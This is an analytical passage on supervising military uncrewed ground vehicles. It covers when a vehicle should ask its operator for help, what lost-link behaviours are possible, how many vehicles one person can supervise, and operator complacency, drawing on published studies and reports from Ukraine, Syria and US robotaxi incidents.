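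The vehicle can reduce the danger by waiting somewhere else. If backing up under trees cuts the added risk to 0.1% a minute, the loss from the 4-minute wait falls to about 8 units plus the time spent reversing, and asking is worthwhile again. Barnes and colleagues describe missile defences that an operator can override until a time limit, after which they act automatically. A supply vehicle could use a much milder version, in which it waits 30 s where it is, then withdraws to the last cover it passed and keeps waiting there.

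### How software detects that it needs help

The simplest method is a fixed threshold. In one version that Jiang and colleagues tested, the robot raised an alert if it moved less than 4 cm in 12 s, or if it covered no new ground for 10 s. Such rules are easy to check and explain, but the movement rule triggers only after the robot has been stuck for 12 s.

A University of Michigan and US Army project that began in 2024 aims to give earlier warning. The Automotive Research Center's *Enhancing UGV Navigation with Adaptive Human Intervention* sets out the project's questions: how far ahead a UGV can detect that it is about to get stuck, what the operator should see to suggest a good waypoint, and whether software can learn from those waypoints so that the operator doesn't have to help again in similar places.

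In a simple kind of planner, the goal pulls the vehicle forward and obstacles push it away, like electric charges. If a long wall lies between the vehicle and its goal, the pull and the push can cancel out, and the vehicle stops. *Local Minima Prediction using Dynamic Bayesian Filtering for UGV Navigation* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2025) describes software that calculates where a vehicle using this planner would get stuck. The software then updates the probability of getting stuck at every step, using the share of sensor readings that hit an obstacle and the share of the relevant area that the vehicle has already seen. The vehicle halts when the probability passes 85%.

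In simulation, Lee and colleagues' software stopped the vehicle in front of a wall at step 100, 8 steps before it would have got stuck, and in a hallway at step 54, 9 steps before. Two earlier methods gave no warning in either case. If each step were 1 m, a vehicle at 10 km/h would get about 3 s of warning, which is too short for a person to respond but might let the vehicle stop somewhere less exposed. Both test cases ended in a trap, so they don't show how often the software would raise a false alarm. The software has not been tried on a real vehicle, and planners that compare thousands of possible paths would need a different calculation.

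In *When to Ask for Help*, Samineni, Thorpe and colleagues (2026) start from that kind of planner. Their ground vehicle gets help from a drone, but the same test could decide when to ask a person. If the vehicle's prospects stay poor for 2 s, the software rescores the 128 paths it is considering, first as if every doubtful patch of ground on them were clear, then as if every one were blocked. It calls the drone only if knowing whether the ground is clear could improve its score by enough. Uncertainty about ground the vehicle was never going to cross doesn't trigger a request.

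Across 180 simulated runs on three off-road routes, the vehicle reached its goal 98.9% of the time and used 88% less drone flying time than continuous mapping did. Each second of flight saved nearly 3 s of driving. On the easiest route, the vehicle reached its goal every time even without the drone, but using it cut the average mission from 128 s to 108 s, including flight time. Field tests covered about 2 km.

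This test is optimistic, as Samineni and colleagues acknowledge, because it counts only the saving from the better answer. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a gap in the bushes is passable, and using it would save 20 minutes. The expected saving is only 2 minutes, so a request that takes 4 minutes isn't worthwhile, but the test would count the full 20. This overestimate matters more when the request goes to a busy person than when it goes to an idle drone.

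Software can also learn from past requests. Jiang and colleagues trained theirs on 134 simulated missions to predict how much progress the robot would make alone and how much human help would add. Then 20 people, mostly novices, supervised a real four-legged robot exploring outdoors while they also checked objects it had detected. Each person did three 10-minute sessions, one with no alerts, one with fixed-threshold alerts and one with learned alerts.

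| Average per session | No alerts | Fixed thresholds | Learned alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts | None | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts that led to useful help | None | 47% | 63% |
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Workload score | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The fixed thresholds produced roughly nine unhelpful alerts per session, compared with about four for the learned version. The learned version also led to significantly more exploration and a lower workload, but participants did not rate its alerts as clearly more useful or trust the robot more.

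The result is encouraging only for competence requests. Training rewarded the robot for covering new ground and did not penalize it for endangering anyone, so nothing in its training encouraged it to ask before passing a clinic or crossing a boundary. It also learned to ask less often where help had rarely led to progress. At a suspected minefield, the most helpful answer may be "stay where you are", which such a policy would count as a failure. Consequence and authority decision points need fixed rules that training can't disable.

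### What to ask the operator

The vehicle's request to the operator should match the decision needed. If the vehicle finds two possible ways round a tree, it can show both and let the operator choose. If it can cross a bridge but needs permission, a yes or no is enough. If it has no usable path, or its map no longer matches the ground, a person may have to take over the driving, which brings back all the problems of latency.

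Some interfaces give a person more control than a choice between options but less than a full takeover. *Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways for a remote operator to guide a vehicle past road works: planning its path, guiding its trajectory and placing waypoints. The interface in *Guiding, not Driving* (2025) replaces remote steering with discrete commands. The 14 people who tried it had extensive experience of driving ground vehicles remotely, some of them in armies.

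Requests can also vary in urgency. *Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface* (Dallas, Qiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation for the US Army that used three levels of urgency, with 66 people each supervising two UGVs. At the lowest level, the vehicle kept its normal speed. At the middle level, it displayed "Caution" and slowed down, and the operator could take over to go faster. At the highest level, it stopped and asked for help by text and sound, and the operator had to drive it past the hazard.

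Their experiment compared ways of training operators, so it doesn't show that three levels work better than one. People performed better in a second trial whether they had reviewed the first with a special display, a screen recording or only a spoken explanation. Every group did some kind of review, so some of the improvement may just be practice. The middle level is still sensible because the operator can ignore it without leaving a vehicle stranded. But an army shouldn't use it for a weak bridge, because the vehicle would cross if the operator didn't respond.

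Asking a person can replace a right decision with a wrong one, even when the question is clear. In January 2026, a self-driving car in Austin, Texas, correctly stopped near a school bus and sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" According to the NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, the worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt.

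A single wrong click should not be enough to release a vehicle from a halt like that. The request could include the image that caused the halt, with the suspected stop arm marked, and require a second confirmation if the answer contradicts what the software detected. This takes a few more seconds, so it makes sense when the halt involves a person or a bridge, but not every time the vehicle stops for a bush.

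The operator also needs enough information to act. *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (2026) focuses on this problem and points out that much earlier research studied when a robot should ask for help but not how much the person already knew about the scene or the controls. An operator who has been watching another screen learns almost nothing from "Help requested." A better message would be "Track blocked. Left path is soft. Right path leaves assigned area by 30 m. Halted under trees." From this, the operator can tell that the right-hand path needs the commander's approval and that there is some time to get it.

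Barnes and colleagues summarise simulated convoy missions in which software suggested route changes. Short explanations made operators less likely to misuse the software's advice, but unnecessary information made them perform worse.

### Too many requests

Requests for a person's help may each be reasonable but together be more than people can answer in time. In December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put traffic lights out across the city. Waymo's driverless taxis could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes asked a person to confirm. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but that a spike in requests created a backlog, and some delayed answers added to the congestion. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune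 (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars.

Waymo had introduced the checks out of caution when it had fewer cars on the road. After the power cut, it changed the software so that the cars would cross dark signals more decisively. The ask-or-continue rule explains why the old setting stopped working. The chance of an error at any one junction may not have changed, but the harm from waiting had risen for every car at once.

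Snow, smoke or jamming could do the same to a group of military vehicles. If five vehicles reach a snow-covered field together and each request takes 65 s, a single operator won't start on the fifth for more than 4 minutes. One solution is to group the requests, so that the operator decides once whether the vehicles should treat snow as passable at low speed, but one wrong answer then affects all five.

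Even the learned alerts in the robot trial came about once every 56 seconds. At that rate, a 72-minute supply run would produce 77 requests, more than enough to make approving them a habit. A farm track should cause far fewer requests than an obstacle course, but an army that sees a rate close to that on a real route should either improve the software or go back to remote driving there.

### Missing requests

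The fewer requests a vehicle makes, the more likely it is to drive on when it should have asked. The operator can still step in if they are watching and recognise the problem. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) had 27 people watch a simulated tracked robot explore four tunnels and step in when they thought it needed help. Novices stepped in significantly earlier than people with more experience, who gave the robot longer to recover on its own. Only five participants counted as experienced, and the limit of one intervention per tunnel may have affected participants' timing.

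Experienced operators are probably right to wait when a robot hesitates at a junction, but waiting would be dangerous if the vehicle were edging onto a weak bridge. Training therefore has to teach operators when they can wait. People also miss things when they are busy. Participants in the outdoor trial found alerts most useful when they were busy checking objects, which is also when they would be least likely to notice a problem that triggered no alert.

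A timer at the operator's station can catch some missing requests. A vehicle travelling at 10 km/h should reach a checkpoint 2 km away in 12 minutes, so an alarm could sound if it hasn't reported passing the checkpoint after 15 minutes. The timer doesn't depend on the vehicle recognising a problem, and it would also catch a frozen computer or a request that never got through. But it wouldn't catch a vehicle that is on schedule and crossing a minefield it hasn't detected. To stop it, someone would need to have marked the minefield on the map or be watching the screen.

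## Deciding what the vehicle does when it loses contact

When the link to its operator fails, a vehicle can't get help from the operator, and the operator can't order it to stop or turn back. The vehicle can only follow its lost-link behaviour, which is whatever it was set in advance to do when contact fails. Somebody chooses that behaviour before departure, even if only by keeping the manufacturer's setting.

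Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian government adviser on defence technology, calls communication "the most important and most difficult issue" for ground robots (Euromaidan Press, *Problem with Ukraine’s 25,000 combat robots isn’t hardware*). He says a robot that loses its control channel either stops or goes out of control. If it keeps moving at 5 m/s (18 km/h), it travels 50 to 100 m without an operator during a dropout of 10 to 20 seconds.

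### How links fail

How a vehicle can regain contact depends on why it lost it. The most common cause is terrain. A ground robot's antenna is close to the ground, so hills, tree lines and buildings block its signal far more than they block an aerial drone's. The Insider's *Robots in arms* reports that radio-controlled Russian robots regularly lose their signal in low-lying ground. A vehicle that has just driven into a hollow can often regain contact by reversing out, and one that has gone out of range can turn back.

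Jamming can cover a wide area and start without warning, so reversing helps only if the edge of the jammed area is close. If a blast breaks the antenna or cuts a fibre-optic cable, moving the vehicle won't restore contact.

The company that provides the link can also cut it off. Russian units used Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX, until a block on unregistered terminals in Ukraine took effect in February 2026. Most of these units then went back to radio, according to The Insider. In March, a Ukrainian battalion commander said soldiers were now accompanying many of the Russian robots on foot, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s ground drones lost Starlink*. Ukrainian officers have a reason to play up such problems, but The Insider also cites Alexei Chadayev, the head of a Russian drone research centre, who admits that Russia now uses ground robots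 less.

Satellite networks fail by accident too. During a global Starlink outage, Ukrainian crews carried out combat missions without a video feed, according to The Standard's *Ukraine says Starlinks global outage hit its military communications*. heise online's *US drones dependent on Starlink, Ukraine seeks its own path* describes a failure that affected US Navy boats and aerial drones during manoeuvres off California. In such outages, every vehicle on the network can lose contact at once, and moving elsewhere won't restore it.

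### How long to wait before reacting

The vehicle and the control station can exchange a short signal several times a second, and the vehicle can treat the link as lost when no signal has arrived for a set time. For a remotely driven vehicle, that time has to be short because nobody is steering once the link is lost. A vehicle moving at 5 m/s that brakes at 4 m/s² stops within about 6 m if it waits half a second before braking, and about 18 m if it waits 3 seconds. A vehicle with no such timer may keep following the last throttle command until it hits something.

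A self-navigating vehicle can drive through short dropouts. Suppose it loses contact ten times, for 20 seconds each time, on a 12 km run at 5 m/s. Halting every time would add just over 3 minutes to a 40-minute trip. Driving on adds no time, but nobody can stop the vehicle for a total of 1 km. The time saved is worth that risk on an empty track but not in a village, so the setting should depend on the place.

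### Five lost-link behaviours

If contact doesn't return, the vehicle has to do something else. Suppose the supply robot is 7 km into its 12 km route, driving itself at 10 km/h, when it loses contact in a hollow. It last had a good signal 300 m back. The planner has chosen a wood 1 km back as its rally point, where vehicles wait if something goes wrong. The bridge it needs a person's approval to cross is 2 km ahead.

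| Behaviour | Distance driven out of contact | Time | Missions it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | A few metres | Seconds | Training, villages, robots that can't drive themselves |
| Retrace the route | 300 m | 2 min | Scouting, or any run over broken ground |
| Go to a rally point | 1 km | 6 min | Long outages, vehicles that someone must recover |
| Continue to the next decision point | 2 km | 12 min | Outward supply runs |
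| Continue to the goal | 5 km | 30 min | Return trips, urgent cargo |

Stopping requires no self-navigation, and a stationary vehicle can't run anybody over. People can also look for it near its last reported position. But in this case the vehicle would stay in the hollow, where the signal doesn't reach, and contact might never return unless somebody sent up a relay drone. It might also block the track. An enemy who learns that the vehicle stops when it's jammed can use jamming to stop it at a place of their choosing.

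Retracing takes the vehicle back over ground it has just crossed, to a place where the link worked. For a scout, it also means moving away from whatever is ahead. Retracing fails when jamming covers the whole route or when the enemy has mined the track behind the vehicle. Navigation errors can also make it fail. If jamming blocks satellite positioning and the vehicle's own position estimate drifts by 1% of the distance travelled, the estimate will be off by 3 m after 300 m. That is enough to put the vehicle off a narrow farm track, so it also needs sensors that can detect the track's edges.

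A rally point can offer cover, and soldiers know to look for a missing vehicle there. But a long route needs several, so that a vehicle near the end of its run doesn't have to drive 10 km back to the only one. An enemy drone can follow a jammed vehicle to the rally point and find whatever else is waiting there. A network outage might also send every vehicle in the area to the same few rally points.

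Continuing to the goal gets the cargo delivered. This is most reasonable on the way home, because friendly forces hold the goal and the vehicle has already driven the route. On the way out, the platoon may have moved, or the enemy may have taken its position, in which case the vehicle would deliver ammunition to the enemy. The vehicle would also cross the bridge without approval, which the decision point is meant to prevent.

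A wounded soldier on board is a strong reason not to stop when the link drops, but software that drives him home solves only part of the problem, because operators also use the link to talk to him. The Insider describes operators who do this throughout the journey. In one case, they tried to calm a wounded man who held a grenade in his hand for part of the way.

Continuing to the next decision point lets the vehicle make progress without taking any decision away from a person. It is probably the best default for an outward supply run, provided the software can drive the route. However, decision points are often exposed. A vehicle waiting at the foot of a bridge is easy to see, so the planner should mark a waiting place under cover, perhaps 200 m short of the bridge. The vehicle also depends on its map, and may drive straight through a minefield that nobody has marked.

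Planners can combine these behaviours. The robot might wait a minute, reverse 300 m, wait five minutes and then carry on towards the bridge. However it is set to drive, an armed vehicle should make its weapon safe as soon as it loses contact, because nobody can then decide whether to fire.

### When permission goes stale

Permission to continue without contact depends on facts that can change, such as where the platoon is and whether the road is clear. If they change after contact is lost, the commander can't update the vehicle.

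Suppose there is a 1% chance each minute that something happens that would have made the commander recall the robot. The chance that the robot's permission is out of date is 11% when it reaches the bridge after 12 minutes, and 26% when it reaches the goal after 30 minutes. If the commander last checked the platoon's position 20 minutes before the link failed, that information is 50 minutes old when the robot reaches the goal, and the chance rises to 39%.

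The time limit on a permission should therefore run from when a person last confirmed the facts, which may be well before the last contact. If the commander will accept a 20% chance that the permission is out of date, the permission expires after 22 minutes. In the last example, the robot would have only 2 minutes left when it lost contact and should go to its rally point. A commander might accept a 20% risk for a load of water but much less for ammunition, which the enemy could use.

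The facts also go out of date at different rates. A commander might rely on an engineer's check of a bridge for days if nobody shells it, but might rely for only a few minutes on a report that a village street is empty. The permission should expire as soon as any one of these facts is out of date. It should also end at once if the vehicle detects something that contradicts the plan, such as people where the planner expected none.

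### The Uran-9 in Syria

In April 2018, A. P. Anisimov, a researcher at a Russian Defence Ministry institute, told a conference in St Petersburg how the Uran-9, an armed robot the size of a small tank, had performed in Syria. According to Defence Blog's *Syrian combat trials expose flaws in Russia’s unmanned mini-tank*, whose figures others have since repeated, operators lost control of it 17 times for up to a minute and twice for up to an hour and a half. Among low-rise buildings, they could control it from only 300 to 500 m away on average. The designers had intended a range of up to 3 km, according to Bendett's *Russian Ground Battlefield Robots* (2018).

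If every loss lasted as long as those limits allow, the 17 short ones would total 17 minutes and the two long ones 3 hours, more than nine-tenths of the time out of contact. A vehicle that waited a minute before doing anything else would have sat out the 17 short losses. But a robot that stopped for 90 minutes would have a 60% chance of being destroyed, assuming the 1% chance per minute of a drone strike used earlier for a vehicle standing in the open. The vehicle therefore needs both a short wait and a plan for long losses.

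The evidence is decent but thin. A Defence Ministry researcher had little obvious reason to exaggerate the faults of a Russian weapon, although Bendett, who studies the Russian military, adds the caution "if true". But C4Defence reports that an industry source told Jane's, a defence publication, that the vehicle had performed well in Syria. The source also said that work was under way on its range, response time and data bandwidth, which suggests that the link needed fixing.

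Several articles about the trial retell the Defence Blog account, sometimes with errors, so the number of articles adds little evidence. Business Insider changed the low-rise buildings to high-rise ones. Army Recognition's *Strong failures of Russian Uran 9 tank robot in Syria* (2018) made the same error and gave the range as 33 to 54 m, about a ninth of the original figure.

The accounts also omit how many vehicles took part and for how long. Nineteen losses of control would be dreadful in 20 hours of driving but quite good in 2,000. Task & Purpose notes that the meaning of "loss of control" is unclear. The National Interest's *This Is the Robot Tank Russia Used in Syria* attributes the losses to hills and buildings blocking the signal, which fits the short range, but Defence Blog gives no cause. None of the accounts describes what the Uran-9 did while out of control, so the trial can't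 show which lost-link behaviour would have worked best.

### The Starshield restriction

Ukraine uses Starshield, the military version of Starlink, to control drones. On the night of 14 October 2026, Ukrainian units began to lose their Starshield connections when drones flew above a certain speed. *Starshield Connectivity Begins Dropping on Ukrainian Drones at Speeds Above 72 km/h* (Safronov, 2026) puts the thresholds between 72 and 161 km/h, depending on the platform.

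Drones flown by Ukraine's 7th Corps lost their Starlink connection for 10 to 20 seconds at speeds of 110 to 120 km/h, according to The Straits Times' *Ukraine says SpaceX limits Starlink operations, disrupting military* (2026). The drones kept flying but became harder to control, and units cancelled some missions. The corps said in NV's *Ukrainian drones lose Starlink signal at speeds as low as 110 km/h* (2026) that flying more slowly would have kept the connection but made the drones easier to shoot down.

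Accounts of the next few days conflict. Meduza's *How Ukraine’s military uses Starlink* (2026) reports that the threshold fell to 60–80 km/h on 15 October and rose again a day later. Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026) reports that it rose to 160 km/h on the 15th. President Trump said on 22 October that SpaceX had removed the limit, but the connection still dropped at about 161 km/h in Ukrainian tests the next morning, according to UNITED24 Media's *Trump Says Starlink Limits Are Gone*. The outlet later reported that the restriction lasted ten days. In mid-November, however, two soldiers told Cook that the 160 km/h cap was still in place (*The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits*, 2026).

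Nobody has accepted responsibility. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said that the US government owns and controls Starshield and that any limits are up to the military and ultimately the president. Meduza (2026) reports that the White House anonymously denied involvement. Militarnyi attributes the restriction to a White House request, but also quotes Kirill Lyukov of the Prytula Foundation, a Ukrainian charity, who doesn't rule out a software glitch. According to President Zelensky, SpaceX denied in November that any restrictions were in place and blamed a technical issue.

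A glitch or a deliberate change could explain the lower thresholds. According to DroneXL (2026), SpaceX introduced a limit of about 75 to 90 km/h on Starlink terminals in January 2026 to stop Russian attack drones. Lyukov says special accounts exempt Ukrainian military users from a similar limit. If those exemptions lapsed, terminals would cut out at 70 to 79 km/h, as at least three units reported. A lapse wouldn't explain the cap at 160 km/h.

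There is no good evidence that the speed limits affected ground robots. The Irish Times (2026) reports that Ukraine's ground systems depend on SpaceX's satellite service, but none of the accounts of the restriction identifies a ground robot that lost its link. The lowest reported threshold, 60 km/h, is six times the speed of the supply robot in the example and above the top speed of 48 km/h in DARPA's published RACER results.

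Two details leave some doubt. An Azov brigade officer quoted in NV's *What SpaceX speed curbs mean for Ukrainian middle strikes* (2026) said that static positions had no trouble but mobile platforms had "certain limitations", which the officer did not name. Safronov reports that the restriction complicated frontline logistics and the use of drones as communications relays. By logistics, Safronov may mean deliveries by aerial cargo drones, which Ukraine also uses. A ground robot that got its signal through a relay drone could have lost contact if the relay flew too fast, but nobody reports that this happened.

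A 5 km/h cap would have directly affected ground robots, as would a complete cut-off like the one Russian units faced in February. Ukraine's forces had no warning of the October restriction, so an army that relies on a service like this can't wait for notice of a change before it sets its lost-link behaviours.

### Whether jamming makes self-navigation necessary

Jamming is one of the strongest arguments for self-navigation. A remotely driven robot needs a working link along its whole route, so the enemy can stop it by breaking the link at any one point. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) describes Russia and Ukraine as competing to develop AI-powered drones that could get round jamming and rely less on operators, and expects both to seek uncrewed systems on the ground as well as in the air. Neither had used such drones at scale by early June 2025. In April 2026, RAND found that the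 autonomous functions of ground robots still tended to be for specific tasks, such as highlighting enemy positions, rather than for driving.

An army can improve the communications link instead of giving the vehicle more autonomy. The Insider reports that Russian units have tried chains of radio relays, small drones that escort the robot, and fibre-optic cable. Chadayev proposes hanging a communications network from balloons. All of these keep a person involved, but a relay drone gives the enemy another target, and a cable limits how far the robot can go. Operators who stay close to the robot to keep the signal lose much of the safety that the robot was meant to provide.

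Using two links helps if they don't fail together. Suppose each is down 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, both are down only 1% of the time, or 24 seconds of a 40-minute run. If the second link is down half the time that the first one is, both are down 5% of the time, or 2 minutes. Two radios may both fail in the same hollow. A radio and a satellite terminal are a better pair, since a hill that blocks one may not block the other.

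The two sides of this argument are partly compatible, because a person who only makes decisions can work over a much slower link than a person who drives remotely. Remote driving might take video at 2,000 kilobits per second. A request for a decision, with one still picture, might be 400 kilobits, which a link of 10 kilobits per second can carry in 40 seconds. A slow signal is also easier to get through jamming, because each bit can last longer. Handing the driving to software can therefore make it easier to keep a person in charge of decisions about the bridge.

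Self-navigation is also vulnerable to jamming if it relies on satellite positioning. After listing the Uran-9's faults, Anisimov called for secure communication channels and navigation systems that could work without satellites.

Jamming is often strongest near the enemy, so a vehicle allowed to continue without contact will use that permission most where a commander would most want a say. One option is to let the vehicle continue without contact over the first 8 km of a 12 km run, for example, but require it to turn back if it loses contact in the last 4 km.

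## Setting how many vehicles one person supervises

When a vehicle stops and requests help, someone must be free to respond. Self-navigation frees few soldiers for other work if every vehicle still has its own operator, so armies would like one person to supervise several. The more vehicles that person supervises, the longer each request waits and the less attention it gets.

Researchers usually estimate the limit from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a vehicle works acceptably without an operator's attention. Interaction time is how long an operator needs to deal with one vehicle before turning to another. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, put the two together:

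maximum number of vehicles = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If a supply vehicle drives for 10 minutes before it needs help, and helping it takes 2 minutes, the operator can help five other vehicles during those 10 minutes and so supervise six in total. Researchers call this number the fan-out. A version of it is still in use, for example in *FleetScape* (2026), a paper on controlling groups of drones.

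Crandall and colleagues offer the formula as an upper bound for identical robots that work independently. Its result is also easy to inflate. Olsen and Goodrich point out in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* that a slower robot has a longer neglect time because it takes longer to reach the next obstacle. At half speed, the supply vehicle might go 20 minutes between requests, and the formula would allow 11 vehicles. Those 11 would cover no more ground in an hour than six at full speed, because each 2 minutes of help still gets a vehicle over the same stretch of track.

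### Why six is too many

Six vehicles at 2 minutes each fill the whole 12-minute cycle. That leaves the operator no time to study the map or answer the radio, and it works only if the vehicles need help in perfect rotation. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite several studies in which people did significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time.

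Real requests overlap. Each vehicle needs attention for one sixth of the time, so if the vehicles are independent, the chance that two or more of n vehicles need it at once is

1 − (5/6)ⁿ − n × (1/6) × (5/6)ⁿ⁻¹

That is 13% with four vehicles and 26% with six. Even these figures are optimistic, because they count every request as finished after 2 minutes, whether or not the operator was free to answer it. The last three columns of the table include waiting time. They assume that driving times average 10 minutes and helping times average 2 minutes, that both vary at random, and that a vehicle stands still until its request is answered.

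| Vehicles | Two or more need help at once (no waiting) | Operator busy | Average wait before help starts | Length of a run with 72 minutes of driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 17% | None | 86 min |
| 2 | 3% | 32% | 20 s | 89 min |
| 4 | 13% | 60% | 1 min 18 s | 96 min |
| 6 | 26% | 81% | 2 min 51 s | 107 min |

If every halt is in the open and the chance of destruction is 1% per minute, as before, a vehicle with its own operator has a 13% chance of being destroyed during its halts. If one operator supervises six vehicles, the chance for each vehicle is 30%.

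Five vehicles would keep the operator busy 72% of the time, so four is the most that keeps the workload below 70%. Cummings and Mitchell's correction, which adds the wait to the interaction time, gives the same answer. With four vehicles, the formula becomes 10 / 3.3 + 1, or about four. With the longer wait that six vehicles cause, it gives only three.

*Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* uses a model in which the maximum number of robots per person is equal to or higher than the simple formula's. In that model, answering requests in a better order than first come, first served also gets much more done. But the simulated robots were surveying an area, a task in which a robot that waits loses only time.

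### Requests that come together

A fallen tree or a jammer can affect every vehicle on the same route. Suppose shared trouble like this is present 10% of the time, and each vehicle needs attention 77% of the time during it and 10% of the time otherwise. Each vehicle still needs attention one sixth of the time on average. The chance that two or more of four vehicles need help at once rises only from 13% to 14%, but the chance that all four do rises from less than 0.1% to about 3.5%. The last vehicle in line then waits 6 minutes.

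A supervisor's average workload doesn't show how long a vehicle might wait when several need help at once. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a paper on training robots to handle objects, estimates that ten robots would keep one person busy between 8.5% and 31% of the time, depending on the task, and warns that such averages put no limit on simultaneous alerts or waiting times. In the busiest task, each robot needed 42 s of help in about 23 minutes. If all ten needed their 42 s at once, the last would wait more than 6 minutes, even though the person would be idle most of the time.

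Planners can spread out some requests by staggering departures. Four vehicles that leave 3 minutes apart reach a bridge 3 minutes apart, which gives the operator time to deal with each before the next arrives. The group then stretches over 1.5 km of track, and staggering doesn't help if a jammer covers the whole stretch. Barnes and colleagues argue in their 2017 report that neglect and interaction times are useful only when somebody can schedule the operator's attention, which combat often makes impractical.

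### Experiments with several vehicles

The US Army Research Laboratory tested larger numbers directly. In *RoboLeader* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2010), 30 people from the Orlando area each supervised four simulated ground robots in one half-hour scenario and eight in another. In each scenario, they had to find ten armed insurgents and ten roadside bombs, and six events forced a robot to change its route. Half the participants used RoboLeader, software that proposed new routes for them to accept or modify.

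| Average per scenario | 4 robots, no aid | 8 robots, no aid | 4 robots, RoboLeader | 8 robots, RoboLeader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found, out of 20 | 15.0 | 12.3 | 15.4 | 12.5 |
| Score on awareness questions | 2.3 | 1.3 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Workload score | 67 | 71 | 61 | 67 |

People supervising eight robots instead of four found fewer targets and knew less about what was going on. RoboLeader, an aid that takes over route planning, shortened missions by about 13%, from 23.8 to 20.7 minutes, but did not significantly improve target detection or awareness. The participants were not trained operators, and soldiers might cope better with eight. The experiment still shows that automating route planning does not free the attention people need for watching.

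Cummings and Mitchell measured how long aircraft waited for their operator's attention. Twelve people, nine of them officers or officer trainees, each supervised four simulated aircraft on strikes against air defences. An aircraft waited 35 s on average when the operator was busy with another, and 264 s when the operator had not noticed that it needed attention. Including these waits cut the estimated number of aircraft one person could supervise by 36% to 67%, depending on which planning aid people had. The same cuts would reduce six vehicles to between two and four.

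Only three people used each version of the aid, and the simulation ran several times faster than real time, so the percentages are rough. A clear alert would also have drawn attention to some of the problems people missed, such as an aircraft circling for no reason. But one version of the aid made matters worse. It highlighted busy periods ahead and suggested ways to avoid them, and people became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they neglected the aircraft.

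Operators also need time to reorient when they return to a neglected vehicle. Crandall and colleagues describe a switching interval, during which the operator works out what the robot is doing and its performance may still be falling. Cummings and Mitchell could not measure this interval separately, because mouse clicks do not show when an operator has understood the situation. An army that times interactions should therefore start the clock when the operator turns to the vehicle, not at the first command. If reorientation adds 30 s to the 2 minutes, four supply vehicles keep the operator busy 69% of the time, with almost nothing to spare for the radio. Three would be a more sensible number for the first tests.

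The formula has some experimental support. Crandall and colleagues measured how 13 people handled simulated robots, used the results to predict how long teams of three robots would take to find nine goals, and then had 24 other people run the teams. The predictions were close except in complicated mazes with the simpler controls, where people finished sooner than predicted by parking robots in different areas and ignoring any that had no goal nearby. This worked in a maze, but an operator who ignored a supply vehicle in the same way might leave it standing in view of the enemy.

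The interface matters too. In *HORUS* (2025), people who could only drive their robots remotely often handled one at a time, while those with a mixed-reality display of the whole team tended to spread the robots out. Average workload was almost the same with either interface.

### One person and a hundred robots

Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* that one person can. At Fort Campbell in November 2021, two trained commanders took shifts directing a swarm of small ground robots and drones through a mock town. Software estimated the commander's workload from measurements such as speech and physical activity, and classed 3.2% of its 12,181 estimates as overload.

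This is consistent with the formula, which counts vehicles that need separate attention. The commanders gave groups orders such as surveying a building, and software could pick the robots and plan their movements. "The commanders weren't physically driving each individual vehicle," Adams told Oregon State University.

The limit should therefore apply to the number of separate decisions, not the number of vehicles. An operator can group the requests of ten supply vehicles at the same bridge, as with the snow-covered field, but ten vehicles at ten different bridges need ten decisions. Mistakes at Fort Campbell also could do little harm, because the robots cost between about $750 and $3,900 each and printed tags stood in for civilians and enemies.

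### Approving without checking

An operator with enough time may still approve whatever the software suggests, which researchers call automation-induced complacency. Chen and colleagues saw a possible sign of it when people with RoboLeader enlarged the robots' video pictures significantly less often than people without it. But both groups found about the same number of targets, so the RoboLeader group may have been clicking more efficiently.

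The Army's later convoy experiments are better evidence because the software was sometimes wrong. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), participants supervised a convoy of a crewed vehicle, a drone and a UGV while the RoboLeader software suggested route changes. *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Automation Bias* reports that the software was 66% reliable, so anyone who approved every suggestion would have been wrong about a third of the time.

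In the first experiment, people had information only about the route they were on. As in the convoy findings mentioned earlier, seeing the software's reasoning reduced complacency, but ambiguous extra details encouraged it. In the second, people also had information about the suggested route, and seeing the reasoning made little difference. Ambiguous details again seemed to encourage complacency, as people made worse choices and decided faster. An explanation is a partial substitute for independent information. An operator who reads "ambush reported on main route" understands the suggestion, but cannot tell from that message whether the other route is mined.

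Requiring people to approve every choice the software makes is not always safer than letting them overrule it. *An Overview of Humans and Autonomy for Military Environments* (Barnes, Chen and colleagues, 2013) reviews a simulation in which pedestrians crossed a robot's path and the software chose the response. Its choices were correct either 60% or 90% of the time. People did best when the software's choice went ahead unless they overruled it. When they had to approve each choice, they more often replaced good decisions with bad ones, although they trusted this arrangement more than full automation.

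That result suits an operator who is watching. In Cummings and Mitchell's most automated version, the aircraft armed and fired unless the operator objected within 30 s. Queued aircraft waited an average of 35 s across the whole experiment, so an operator busy with one vehicle could lose the chance to object to another. At a weak bridge or a boundary, the vehicle should stay where it is if the operator doesn't respond.

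### Alerts that are often wrong

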